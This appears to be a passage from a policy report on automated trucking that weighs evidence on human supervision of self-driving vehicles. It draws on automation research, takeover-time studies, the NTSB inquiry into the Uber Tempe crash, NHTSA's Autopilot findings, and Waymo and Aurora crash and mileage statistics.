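In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies and argued that human oversight can shift responsibility for a faulty system from the agencies and companies behind it to the workers who operate it. He proposed that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that people can oversee it as planned, and submit both claims to public review. Green studied government decisions, so the parallel with trucks is inexact, but a similar test would be useful. A legislature that required a person on board would need evidence that operators catch the software's errors, and a developer that relied on remote staff would need the same evidence about them.

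Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that lawmakers often add a person without deciding what the person is for. They identify nine possible roles, including correcting errors, bearing responsibility and preserving a job (the "warm body" role). Someone there to correct errors needs practice, working controls and enough warning, while someone there to bear responsibility needs enough control for the blame to be fair. Preserving a job requires only a paid place on board. On-board bills tend to assign all of these roles to one operator, but specify little beyond a licence and a seat in the vehicle.

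The BUILD America 250 Act would assign responsibility more directly by giving the manufacturer a human driver's duties for real-time driving at Levels 4 and 5. But Wood lists the fleet, the remote operator and the maintenance provider among the parties who might be liable, and a clause about driving would not necessarily settle who is responsible for worn brakes. Supporters of requiring a person on board can also reply that a company cannot be imprisoned as a driver can.

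Still, the clause would apply whether or not anyone was aboard, so a law can make someone accountable for the software without putting a person in the cab. The accountability argument is stronger for work the person controls, such as securing the load or refusing to leave with a damaged tyre.

### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to questions that evidence could answer:

- **Do operators catch the software's mistakes?** A requirement has a direct safety benefit only if they prevent more crashes than they cause by intervening wrongly.
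- **How do driverless trucks compare with professional drivers on the same roads?** A comparison with all motorists, or with robotaxis in cities, does not answer this.
- **Would carriers use automated trucks that need a paid operator?** If not, a general requirement mostly preserves human driving, with whatever risks and benefits that has.
- **Can anyone outside the company check a safety case?** Waiting for proof makes little sense if nobody independent can recognise it.
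- **Can remote staff and roadside crews do the rest of a driver's work?** If they cannot, a person may be worth having on board even if they never touch the wheel.

The sides also disagree about what to do until the answers are known. Wood would keep drivers in trucks until independent tests show they are unnecessary. Newsom would let companies remove the drivers in stages, under a regulator that can suspend their permits.

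## Can a person supervise a vehicle that rarely fails?

People can often catch an automated vehicle's problems when those problems develop slowly or set off an alarm. They are much worse at catching a sudden error that the software has not detected, and they get less practice as the software improves. Rules that require an on-board operator rely on that person to watch a truck drive itself for hours and step in when it makes a mistake. Psychologists studied this kind of work in factories and cockpits decades before companies put driverless trucks on the road.

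### Why good automation makes supervision harder

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that designers who consider people unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people. The operator usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes both tasks harder.

A vehicle that rarely fails is hard to supervise, partly because the operator has so few mistakes to catch. Suppose a truck averages 50 miles per hour and its software makes a dangerous mistake once every 10,000 miles. An operator who works 40 hours a week will see a mistake about every five weeks. If engineers improve the software until it makes one such mistake per million miles, the operator will see one roughly every ten years.

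Bainbridge, citing vigilance research from 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if there is very little to see. A highway gives an operator more to look at than a factory dial does, so the half-hour limit may not apply exactly to driving. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes the overall findings on cars that steer and control speed under a driver's supervision as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on.

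Meanwhile, the operator comes to trust the software. Each uneventful hour is evidence that it works, so the operator reasonably expects the next hour to be uneventful too. According to Bainbridge, operators do not monitor automatic equipment effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. Researchers call this automation complacency, although it is less of a character flaw than the term implies.

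Bainbridge also noted that people lose physical skills they do not use, particularly the judgement of when to act and how strongly. An experienced operator corrects a process smoothly, while an inexperienced one overshoots and has to correct again. In a truck, overshooting might mean steering back into the lane too sharply. Bainbridge warned too that the first people to supervise an automated plant had learned how it behaved by running it manually, and that later generations would not have that experience. In trucking, the first on-board operators will probably be veteran drivers, but someone who starts the job in ten years may hold a commercial licence and have driven very little freight.

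When the software fails, the operator has to act in a situation that is probably unusual, since the software handles the ordinary ones. Bainbridge concluded that the operator then needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

Better software can make a truck safer even if its operator becomes less attentive. Suppose one truck's software makes 100 dangerous mistakes over some distance, and an alert operator catches 90 of them, leaving ten. Another truck's software makes only one mistake over the same distance, and a bored operator has a 50% chance of catching it, leaving half a mistake on average. The second truck has one-twentieth as many uncaught mistakes, but its operator corrects only half a mistake on average, compared with 90 for the first. As software improves, an operator adds less safety because there are fewer mistakes to catch and the operator catches a smaller share of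 them.

### More automation, worse recovery

Experiments support much of Bainbridge's account. Eighteen experiments compared lower with higher degrees of automation, mostly with students doing simulated tasks in fields such as aviation and process control. Overall, performance in routine work improved as automation increased. Nine also tested how people performed when the automation broke down and they had to do the task manually. Those who had been using more automation generally did worse.

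A rank correlation measures how consistent such a pattern is, but not how large the changes are. It runs from −1 to +1, where +1 means that performance improved with every increase in automation. The average was +0.51 for routine work and −0.34 for recovery from a breakdown. People's awareness of what was happening also tended to fall as automation increased, with an average correlation of −0.29 across 11 experiments.

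The pattern was stronger in experiments comparing automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also helps to choose or carry out an action. In these experiments, the correlations were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 for recovery. The second figure comes from at most six experiments, so its exact size is unreliable. The negative correlation is still a concern for on-board operators, because an ADS makes all the driving choices. Having to choose when to change lanes probably helps a driver keep track of the traffic.

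The experiments also showed no middle level of automation that improves routine work without making recovery harder. A designer who wants people to recover well from failures has to let them make some of the decisions and accept that routine performance may suffer.

### How quickly can a driver take over?

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies measured the time from a warning or critical event until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. They reported 520 average times for different groups and conditions, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

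The range is so wide partly because drivers take longer when they have more time. In one experiment, people who had to brake for a red stop sign took 0.87 seconds on average. In another, people who saw a 60-second countdown took almost 20 seconds, though they may not have needed that long. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, 2025), a review of takeover research, reports that drivers with more time generally take over more slowly but perform better.

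Zhang and colleagues also compared conditions within the same study, which gives a better idea of what makes drivers slower or faster.

| Condition | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device, such as a phone | 1.33 seconds slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand (few studies) | 1.19 seconds slower |
| Looking at something else with hands free | 0.29 seconds slower |
| Receiving a takeover warning rather than none | 0.58 seconds faster |
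| Hearing a warning rather than only seeing one (few studies) | 1.41 seconds faster |
| Taking over for the second time in an experiment | 1.00 second faster |

These results probably overstate how well an operator would perform in a real truck. Of the 520 averages, 486 came from conditions in which the driver received a takeover warning, but an ADS gives no warning when it fails to detect its own mistake. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and someone in a driving simulator has good reason to expect that something is about to happen, unlike an operator who last took over several months ago.

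Martens and Zhang, who co-wrote the meta-analysis, cautioned in a 2020 presentation, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, that individual takeover times could be much longer than the averages, and that collisions are outliers. They added that the meta-analysis measured how soon people took over, but not how well they drove afterwards.

Professional truck drivers might do better than the average participant. The meta-analysis does not show whether they do, because vehicle type is not among the 18 variables that Zhang and colleagues compared across studies. However, even a very good driver cannot stop a loaded truck as quickly as a car.

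At 65 miles per hour, a truck covers about 29 metres every second, so if the operator needs three seconds to take over, the truck travels 87 metres before braking begins. If it then slows by 5 metres per second every second, a plausible rate for hard braking on a dry road, it needs another 84 metres to stop, for a total of 171 metres.

Suppose the software fails to recognise a stopped car 120 metres ahead. An operator who is already watching the car and brakes after one second stops with about 6 metres to spare. An operator who takes three seconds to brake hits it at about 51 miles per hour, which could easily kill everyone in the car.

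### Acting is quicker than understanding

Pressing the brake is only part of taking over. An operator can brake within two seconds without knowing whether there is a motorcycle alongside or a van close behind. A quick reaction may be enough if braking in a straight line is the right response, but an operator who has to swerve needs to know what is in the next lane.

Bainbridge described a similar problem in industrial plants. People who ran plants manually sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who takes over suddenly has to act without that preparation and with very little information. A highway scene is simpler than a chemical plant, so a driver should need much less than 15 minutes, but probably more than the time it takes to reach the brake.

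Of two earlier reviews that Zhang and colleagues discuss, one considered less than 7 seconds too short for a fully distracted driver to take over successfully, and the other judged 10 seconds adequate. A truck at 65 miles per hour travels about 200 metres in 7 seconds and 290 metres in 10. An ADS can easily give that much warning when it reaches the edge of a mapped area, but not when it has just misjudged a stopped car.

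### The crash in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents in the United States. Its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is an unusually detailed account of a supervisor failing to catch an automated vehicle's mistake.

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental ADS was traveling through Tempe, Arizona, at about 45 miles per hour with an operator in the driver's seat. A woman was walking a bicycle across the road where there was no crosswalk. The table shows what the software and the operator did in the last six seconds before the car hit her.

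| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other"; predicts no collision | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle outside the SUV's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other", partly in the SUV's path; plans to steer around her | Looking down |
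| 1.2 | Identifies an emergency, but holds back from braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Steers left |

The SUV hit the woman at 39 miles per hour and killed her. The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software had detected the woman in plenty of time but never correctly predicted her path. Each time it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not use them to detect that she was moving steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber's engineers had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

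Uber's design relied on the operator in an emergency. Its engineers worried that false alarms would make the SUV brake hard for no reason, so they programmed a one-second delay in which the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. But the software did not alert the operator during that second. If it then calculated that its permitted braking could not prevent a collision, it did not brake hard even to lessen the impact.

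The operator's phone streamed a television show throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the SUV was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators that she had been attending to the SUV's tablet just before the crash, but its records showed that she had not touched it for about 19 minutes.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The streetlights were on, and nothing blocked the operator's view for the last 5.6 seconds. Given the road grip that police measured, hard braking from 45 miles per hour would have stopped the SUV in about 22 metres. An operator who began to brake two seconds before the collision, roughly 40 metres away, could have stopped well short of the pedestrian.

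Earlier in the trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the same operator took control three seconds after an alert that the ADS was disengaging. Her training and the location of her phone were the same as at the time of the crash. She knew from the alert that she was needed, but she got no warning about the woman in the road until it was too late.

### What Uber had removed

Uber had removed two safeguards that might have prevented the death. The Volvo came with collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched them off whenever the ADS was driving. Uber and Volvo considered the two systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the woman walked. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the SUV to under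 10 miles per hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the braking might have done worse in reality.

Uber had also cut the number of operators in each test vehicle from two to one. Until the autumn of 2017, the driver was responsible for watching the road, and a second operator in the passenger seat recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more vehicles. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber made this change less than five months before the crash, while General Motors' Cruise still used two people.

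Uber argued that its new tablet made recording events simple enough for one person. But the operator in Tempe was distracted by a television show, not by recording events. A second operator would have been more useful for watching the road than for recording events, and might have objected to the show. Uber also relied heavily on operators to report each other, because managers usually checked the cameras inside the vehicles only after someone had reported a possible violation. With only one operator, nobody else was in the vehicle to report one.

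The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to address automation complacency as contributing factors. The others were Arizona's lax supervision of testing and the pedestrian's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and prosecutors charged only the operator.

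### Are trained operators different?

Supporters of on-board requirements can reply that a trained professional differs from a motorist who has bought a car with driver assistance. An employer can choose operators carefully, teach them the software's weaknesses, monitor their work and dismiss those who break the rules. These are real advantages. A single fatal crash also cannot show how often operators succeed, and investigators do not write long reports about the times an operator braked and a pedestrian crossed safely.

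However, the Tempe operator had been trained. Uber's course lasted at least three weeks and included exercises on a closed track with motorised dummies that stepped into the road away from crosswalks. It taught operators to keep their hands just above the wheel and a foot just above the brake. She had driven the same route 73 times with the ADS on and had received an award for her performance. The NTSB ruled out her licence, her experience and her knowledge of the system as factors. A law requiring only a licence and training would not have addressed what went wrong.

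Employers can also monitor operators. Uber had a camera pointing at the operator, but investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed the recordings of her before the crash. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. It dismissed nine and retrained the rest. The checks were infrequent, so more operators probably broke the rules than were caught.

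After the crash, Uber introduced real-time monitoring of operators' attention and went back to two people per vehicle. The NTSB said these changes began to address the problem. A system that sounds an alarm when someone looks down for several seconds would probably have helped in Tempe, where the longest glance lasted almost half a minute. It would be less effective with an operator who looks at the road while thinking about something else. Bainbridge had earlier observed a similar problem in plants that made operators keep a written log to hold their attention, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

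Two people should miss fewer hazards than one. If each missed 30% of hazards independently, the pair would miss 9%. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because two people in the same quiet cab get bored at the same time, and each may assume that the other is watching. Paying a second person would make automated trucking even less attractive to a carrier.

Limits on working hours help with fatigue more than with boredom. Uber allowed up to 10 hours of driving a day and required a break after 4.5 hours, but Bainbridge thought people could watch effectively for only half an hour. Mitchell and colleagues suggest rotating the people who oversee AI agents, and a carrier with two operators in a truck could do the same. Shorter shifts would probably not have prevented the Tempe crash, though, because it happened after only 39 minutes on public roads and the NTSB ruled out fatigue.

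Practice is a more promising remedy for fading skills. Drivers in Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis were one second faster the second time they took over. A vehicle at 65 miles per hour travels 29 metres in that time. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process manually for a short period in each shift, much as the Teamsters have proposed for railway engineers. Otherwise, she thought they needed simulator training, with a very realistic simulator if they had to learn fast reactions. Because operators can't rehearse faults that nobody has foreseen, she recommended teaching general strategies rather than specific responses.

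Bainbridge thought it would be a mistake to make the software fail on purpose to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. Deliberate failures would also be dangerous on a public road.

None of these measures makes the work itself much better. Bainbridge called monitoring one of the worst types of job because it is very boring but very responsible, and gives people no chance to build the skills the responsibility demands. She knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Uber's operators could not switch to manual driving in the same way, because their job was to test the software. The Tempe operator worked in the evening and at night, and had finished her previous shift at about three in the morning. Carriers may find it hard to keep skilled drivers in a job that is mostly monitoring.

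### Which failures can a supervisor catch?

Whether an operator can help depends mostly on how much time they have and whether they are alerted. Bainbridge thought manual intervention could work if a process could safely be left for several minutes while the operator found out what was wrong. For somewhat faster failures, highly practised responses might give the operator more time. If a failure did its damage within a few seconds and without warning, she saw no alternative to a reliable automatic response. She thought engineers should not build the process if they could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

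The table applies this reasoning to an automated truck. The last column is a judgement based on the evidence above, not a measured success rate.

| Failure | Time available | What tells the operator | Can an attentive operator catch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow begins to fall on a truck designed for clear weather | Minutes | Visible through the windscreen | Yes |
| Truck stops at a closed lane and cannot find a way past | Minutes | Truck is stationary | Yes |
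| Truck reaches the end of its mapped route | 10 seconds or more | Planned alarm | Usually |
| A sensor fails and the ADS disengages | A few seconds | Sudden alarm | Often, if the road ahead is clear |
| A tyre slowly loses pressure while the steering compensates | Minutes | Little, unless there is a pressure gauge or alarm | Not reliably without an alarm |
| Software misclassifies a person crossing a lit road | Around 5 seconds | Only the view of the road | Often, but a distracted operator will miss it |
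| Software steers suddenly towards the next lane | A second or less | Movement of the truck | Rarely |

A gradual failure, such as a slow puncture, can be hard to notice. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by correcting for its effects until it no longer can. A driver who is steering might feel the truck pulling to one side, but an operator whose hands are off the wheel will not. An automatic pressure sensor is a better safeguard against this fault than a person.

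The Tempe crash belongs in the most difficult part of the table. The woman was visible for long enough that an attentive person could probably have saved her, so humans can sometimes catch a silent error. But the operator had to be watching during those five seconds, after the fleet had driven the same route about 50,000 times. An on-board requirement can put someone in the seat, but it is much harder to require by law that the person stay attentive through all the uneventful hours beforehand.

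## What do crash records show with and without a person at the wheel?

Waymo's driverless cars crash much less often than human drivers on city streets in the same areas, and researchers outside the company have found the same. The evidence on supervised vehicles is much weaker. Driver assistance has not clearly reduced crashes among ordinary motorists, and nobody has published figures showing how many crashes a professional operator prevents in a vehicle that can drive itself. Driverless trucks, the subject of most bills that would require a human on board, have covered so few miles that their crash record is compatible with almost any level of safety.

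### Motorists with driver assistance

The American insurance industry's studies of supervised driving cover consumers rather than trained operators. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), compared cars of the same make with different equipment. Some had crash avoidance features, which warn the driver or brake in an emergency. Others also had partial automation, a Level 2 system that keeps the car centred in its lane and a set distance from the car ahead.

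In HLDI's analysis of insurance claims, Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other vehicles, according to IIHS (2024). Adding Nissan's partial automation brought no further benefit. BMWs and Minis from 2013 to 2017 with the same two features had 13% fewer claims, and those that also had adaptive cruise control, which adjusts speed to the traffic ahead, had 25% fewer. Partial automation again brought no statistically significant further reduction.

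Jessica Cicchino of IIHS then studied police-reported crashes of the same models in 17 states. Her first results looked better for partial automation. Rogues with partial automation ran into the vehicle ahead 62% less often than Rogues with no crash avoidance features. For Rogues with only warning and emergency braking, the reduction was 49%. The Rogues with partial automation also had 44% fewer crashes that began with the car leaving its lane.

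But the benefit was just as large on slow roads, where drivers have little reason to use the system. Below 37 miles per hour, its lane centring works only behind another vehicle. The differences were also greatest in the dark, and Cicchino found that Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have decent headlights, which may explain part of the improvement. For BMWs, she found no significant effect on lane departure crashes.

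Neither study had data on whether the driver had the system switched on when the crash happened. Most drivers use partial automation only occasionally, so the miles they drove without it could hide a real benefit or a modest increase in crashes. The cars were also five to eleven years old by 2024, and newer systems may work better. Still, emergency braking, which doesn't depend on a driver who has been watching a computer steer, showed a clear benefit in the same data.

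### What NHTSA found about Autopilot

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system for consumers. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. Investigators set aside 377 because the evidence was inconclusive, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged, or Autopilot was unrelated to the crash.

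In 211 crashes, the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, killing 14 people in total. For 109 of these crashes, investigators were able to estimate how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

More than half the drivers had at least five seconds to react, about as long as the Uber operator in Tempe had. In a partly different set of 135 crashes, 82% of drivers either did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. In one 2023 crash, a Tesla at highway speed seriously injured a minor getting off a school bus in North Carolina. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver could have seen the bus and the pedestrian in time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

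These drivers had passed Tesla's own attention check, but passing it did not mean they were watching the road. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining a capable system with weak checks on the driver. Engadget's *NHTSA concludes Tesla Autopilot investigation after linking the system to 14 deaths* reported that the agency had blamed driver misuse, but NHTSA also treated the pattern as a safety defect in the car. In December 2023, Tesla recalled every model with Autopilot. Teslarati reported that when NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024, it opened another into whether the recall had worked.

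Some crashes involved more than inattention. In 55, the driver seems to have moved the wheel and turned off automatic steering without realising it, while the car continued to control its own speed. Forty-three of these crashes happened less than five seconds later. Other manufacturers' systems paused when the driver steered and then resumed by themselves. A truck operator could make the same mistake even with a commercial licence.

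The investigation cannot show how often drivers fail, because it examined only crashes. Tesla's own crash rates cannot show this either, because the company mostly learns of crashes in which airbags or similar devices deploy, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police.

False braking may be a smaller problem for these drivers. NHTSA closed a separate investigation of Teslas that slowed suddenly on the highway with nothing ahead, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers. It did not rule out a defect. A loaded truck that brakes for no reason could be more dangerous, particularly to a car following closely.

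There is less public evidence on Tesla's more advanced supervised system, Full Self-Driving. Of NHTSA's 956 crashes, 75 involved a test version of the system, and one of those was fatal. In mid-2026, Tesla settled a lawsuit over another deadly crash, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

Robotaxi monitors differ from motorists because watching the car is their job. Comparing Tesla's robotaxis with and without safety monitors would be useful, but it would require the mileage for each. Companies must report crashes to the government, but not their mileage or whether a human driver was involved. Only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

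### Waymo's record with nobody at the wheel

In 2025, Waymo's researchers published a peer-reviewed comparison of human drivers with Waymo's cars, covering 56.7 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reported 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Suspected serious injuries fell by 85%, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

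By June 2026 the total had reached 271.3 million miles in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table shows Waymo's published results for that period. It counts crashes regardless of fault and injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside the Waymo car.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
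| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The last row represents about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

The human figures come from police records for passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo raised the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police, and gave more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they make human drivers look worse.

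Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), researchers at IIHS, checked the claim with a different method in *Rise of the machines*. They started with the crash reports that companies must file with NHTSA, which include very minor incidents, such as a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. They read each crash description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police. Only 22% of the 736 eligible crashes, which came from several companies, met that standard, even when doubtful cases were counted as meeting it.

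Over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024, Waymo had 1.28 such crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers (margin of error 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, almost the same as Waymo's own figure. The judgements were subjective, the paper had not yet been peer reviewed, and the mileage data still came from Waymo. But the researchers did not adjust for unreported crashes, an adjustment that would have made Waymo look better.

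The results varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, though that figure is based on two crashes. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes there.

The San Francisco results also depend heavily on the choice of benchmark. Waymo compared its cars there with human drivers who have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues' human rate for the wider urban area was 1.27. Allowing for unreported crashes would raise the lower figure only to about 1.9, so most of the gap probably comes from which streets each method counts. Against a rate of 1.9, Waymo's cars would still have far fewer injury crashes in San Francisco, but the reduction would be about 64% instead of the 90% that the company reports.

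### Is the comparison fair?

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites critics who object that Waymo compares new cars full of sensors with an average fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers. They think Waymo's lower accident rate mainly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. A study with the reinsurer Swiss Re partly addresses this objection. Over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and 92% fewer than human-driven cars of all ages.

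The types of crash Waymo avoids also count against the objection. Emergency braking mainly prevents a car from hitting the one in front, so it could hardly account alone for Waymo's reduction at intersections, where its cars had 15 injury crashes and human drivers would have had 404. The reduction in front-to-rear injury crashes was smaller, at 48%, partly because other drivers can still run into Waymo's cars from behind.

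Driverless cars also often travel empty. About half of the Waymo cars in Teoh and colleagues' 64 driverless crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure, which makes injury rates look better than the driving alone would justify. Airbag figures avoid this problem because airbags deploy in empty cars too, and Waymo's reduction on that measure is just as large.

The human drivers in both comparisons include people who were drunk, tired or texting, so neither shows how driverless cars compare with professional drivers.

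The results may also not apply elsewhere. Quartz (2026) reported analysts' concern that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Teoh and colleagues warned against extending their findings to other companies or to Waymo's future locations. Cruise, which ran driverless taxis in San Francisco until October 2023, had 41 driverless crashes serious enough to be counted, but nobody can tell whether its cars were safer than human drivers without knowing how many miles they drove.

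### Mistakes that crash rates miss

Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that company dashboards that combine results can serve as public relations and play down unusual failures, according to Infobae. Several of Waymo's recent problems hardly affect its crash rate. In April 2026 one of its cars drove into flood water in San Antonio, and Waymo recalled 3,500 vehicles, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). A month earlier, another car tried to enter a Houston carpool lane the wrong way.

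Waymo also recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, Claims Journal reported in July. Its cars had repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. The National Transportation Safety Board opened an investigation after a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old in a school zone, causing minor injuries. NHTSA plans tests of how automated vehicles behave in particular situations and hopes to finish the new requirements before President Trump's term ends.

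An attentive person on board could probably have prevented some of these failures. Flood water and construction signs are usually visible for several seconds, which gives an operator time to brake. But the driver in North Carolina was at the wheel and still hit someone leaving a school bus. These incidents are not enough to estimate how often an operator would help.

The construction zone failures matter most for trucks. Developers want driverless trucks to drive mostly on freeways, but Waymo's published crash comparison leaves out freeways because the company's cars have driven too few miles on them. The best evidence for driverless vehicles therefore comes from light cars on city streets.

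### How far have driverless trucks driven?

*The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026* (Paxton, 2026) reports that Aurora's trucks had covered 440,000 miles by June 2026. Waymo's cars have driven about 600 times as far. FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026) reported the second-generation trucks in July, so most or all of Aurora's miles came from trucks it is now replacing.

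The number of driverless trucks is growing much faster than the evidence about their safety. The carrier Charger Logistics has agreed to run 500 trucks with Aurora's system, to be delivered in 2027 and 2028, according to Land Line's *Aurora ramping up its driverless truck production*. The Truck Safety Coalition, which opposed the federal exemption on warning beacons, complained that regulators had let the industry experiment "with such a scarcity of information".

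Aurora has competitors. FleetOwner's *Autonomous notes* (2026) reported in October that Volvo and its partners had launched an automated service in Texas, and Kodiak is also focusing on highways. No federal rule requires these companies to publish their mileage, and without it a crash count would be of little use, because two crashes would be alarming over 100,000 miles but excellent over 10 million.

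Miles described as "driverless" may include some with a person in the driver's seat. In 2025, Land Line reported that Aurora had put people back in the driver's seat of trucks it had described as driverless. By October 2026, its chief executive, Chris Urmson, was telling shareholders that the trucks hauled freight for major carriers "with nobody behind the wheel". If someone sat in the driver's seat for some of Aurora's miles, what those miles show about safety depends on what that person could do. Someone who only watched would not have changed the truck's record, while someone who could brake might have prevented a crash that the software would have caused. A mileage total that combines both kinds of miles gives little evidence of how the truck drives by itself.

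### What no deaths in 440,000 miles would prove

If none of Aurora's miles included a fatal crash, that record would put an upper limit on its fatal crash rate. If fatal crashes happen independently at a constant rate of *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *N* miles is e^(−*rN*), which is about 5% when *rN* is 3. So after *N* miles without a fatal crash, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*N*.

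For 440,000 miles, this upper limit is about 680 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. An often-quoted average for American driving is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If each fatal crash is counted as one death, the record is consistent with any death rate from zero to more than 600 times that average. Even a fleet ten times as deadly as the average would have had about a 95% chance of driving 440,000 miles without a death.

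The same formula gives the distance a fleet must drive to show that it is no worse than a chosen benchmark. Trucks are heavier than cars and spend more time on highways, so the table includes two plausible rates for large trucks as well as the average for all driving. The last row uses the rate for human drivers on city streets in Teoh and colleagues' study, about 2.2 fatal crash involvements per 100 million miles. The final column assumes a fleet of 200 trucks, each driving 150,000 miles a year.

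| Benchmark, per 100 million miles | Miles needed with no fatal crash | Time for 200 trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 1.09 | 275 million | 9 years |
| 1.5 | 200 million | Nearly 7 years |
| 2 | 150 million | 5 years |
| 2.2 | 136 million | 4.5 years |

A single fatal crash, even one caused by another driver, would raise these distances by more than half. With the first benchmark, the fleet would need about 435 million miles instead of 275 million. Proving that the trucks are safer than the benchmark, rather than just no worse, would take even more miles. Waymo has 271 million miles and says that is not yet enough to judge deaths separately.

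If Aurora reaches its target of 30,000 trucks by 2030, the fleet could drive 275 million miles in about three weeks. That mileage would provide the evidence quickly, but only after many trucks were already on the road.

Less serious crashes provide evidence sooner because they are more common. At the human rate of 4.06 police-reportable crashes per million miles in Teoh and colleagues' study, about 740,000 miles without a crash would be enough. Aurora had not driven that far by June. Highways probably have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a truck would need more crash-free miles there. Minor crashes are also an imperfect guide to deaths, since a truck that rarely scrapes parked cars might still fail to detect a stopped one at 65 miles per hour.

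The calculation also assumes that the truck stays the same. If engineers change the software every few weeks, the older miles were driven with different software. Developers can reasonably argue that updates usually improve safety, but an update can also introduce a new fault that even a long record with the old version would not reveal.

### Why nobody can isolate the operator's effect

None of the existing records compares the same automated trucks on the same roads with and without an operator, which would directly test a requirement to have one on board.

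| Record | Person at the wheel | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| IIHS and HLDI studies | Consumers | Whether the system was on |
| Autopilot investigation | Consumers | Miles driven and crashes avoided |
| Waymo's supervised driving | Professional operators | Miles driven |
| Waymo's driverless service | Nobody | The same cars and streets with an operator |
| Aurora's trucks | Nobody, or a person in the driver's seat | Enough miles, and a breakdown by who was aboard |

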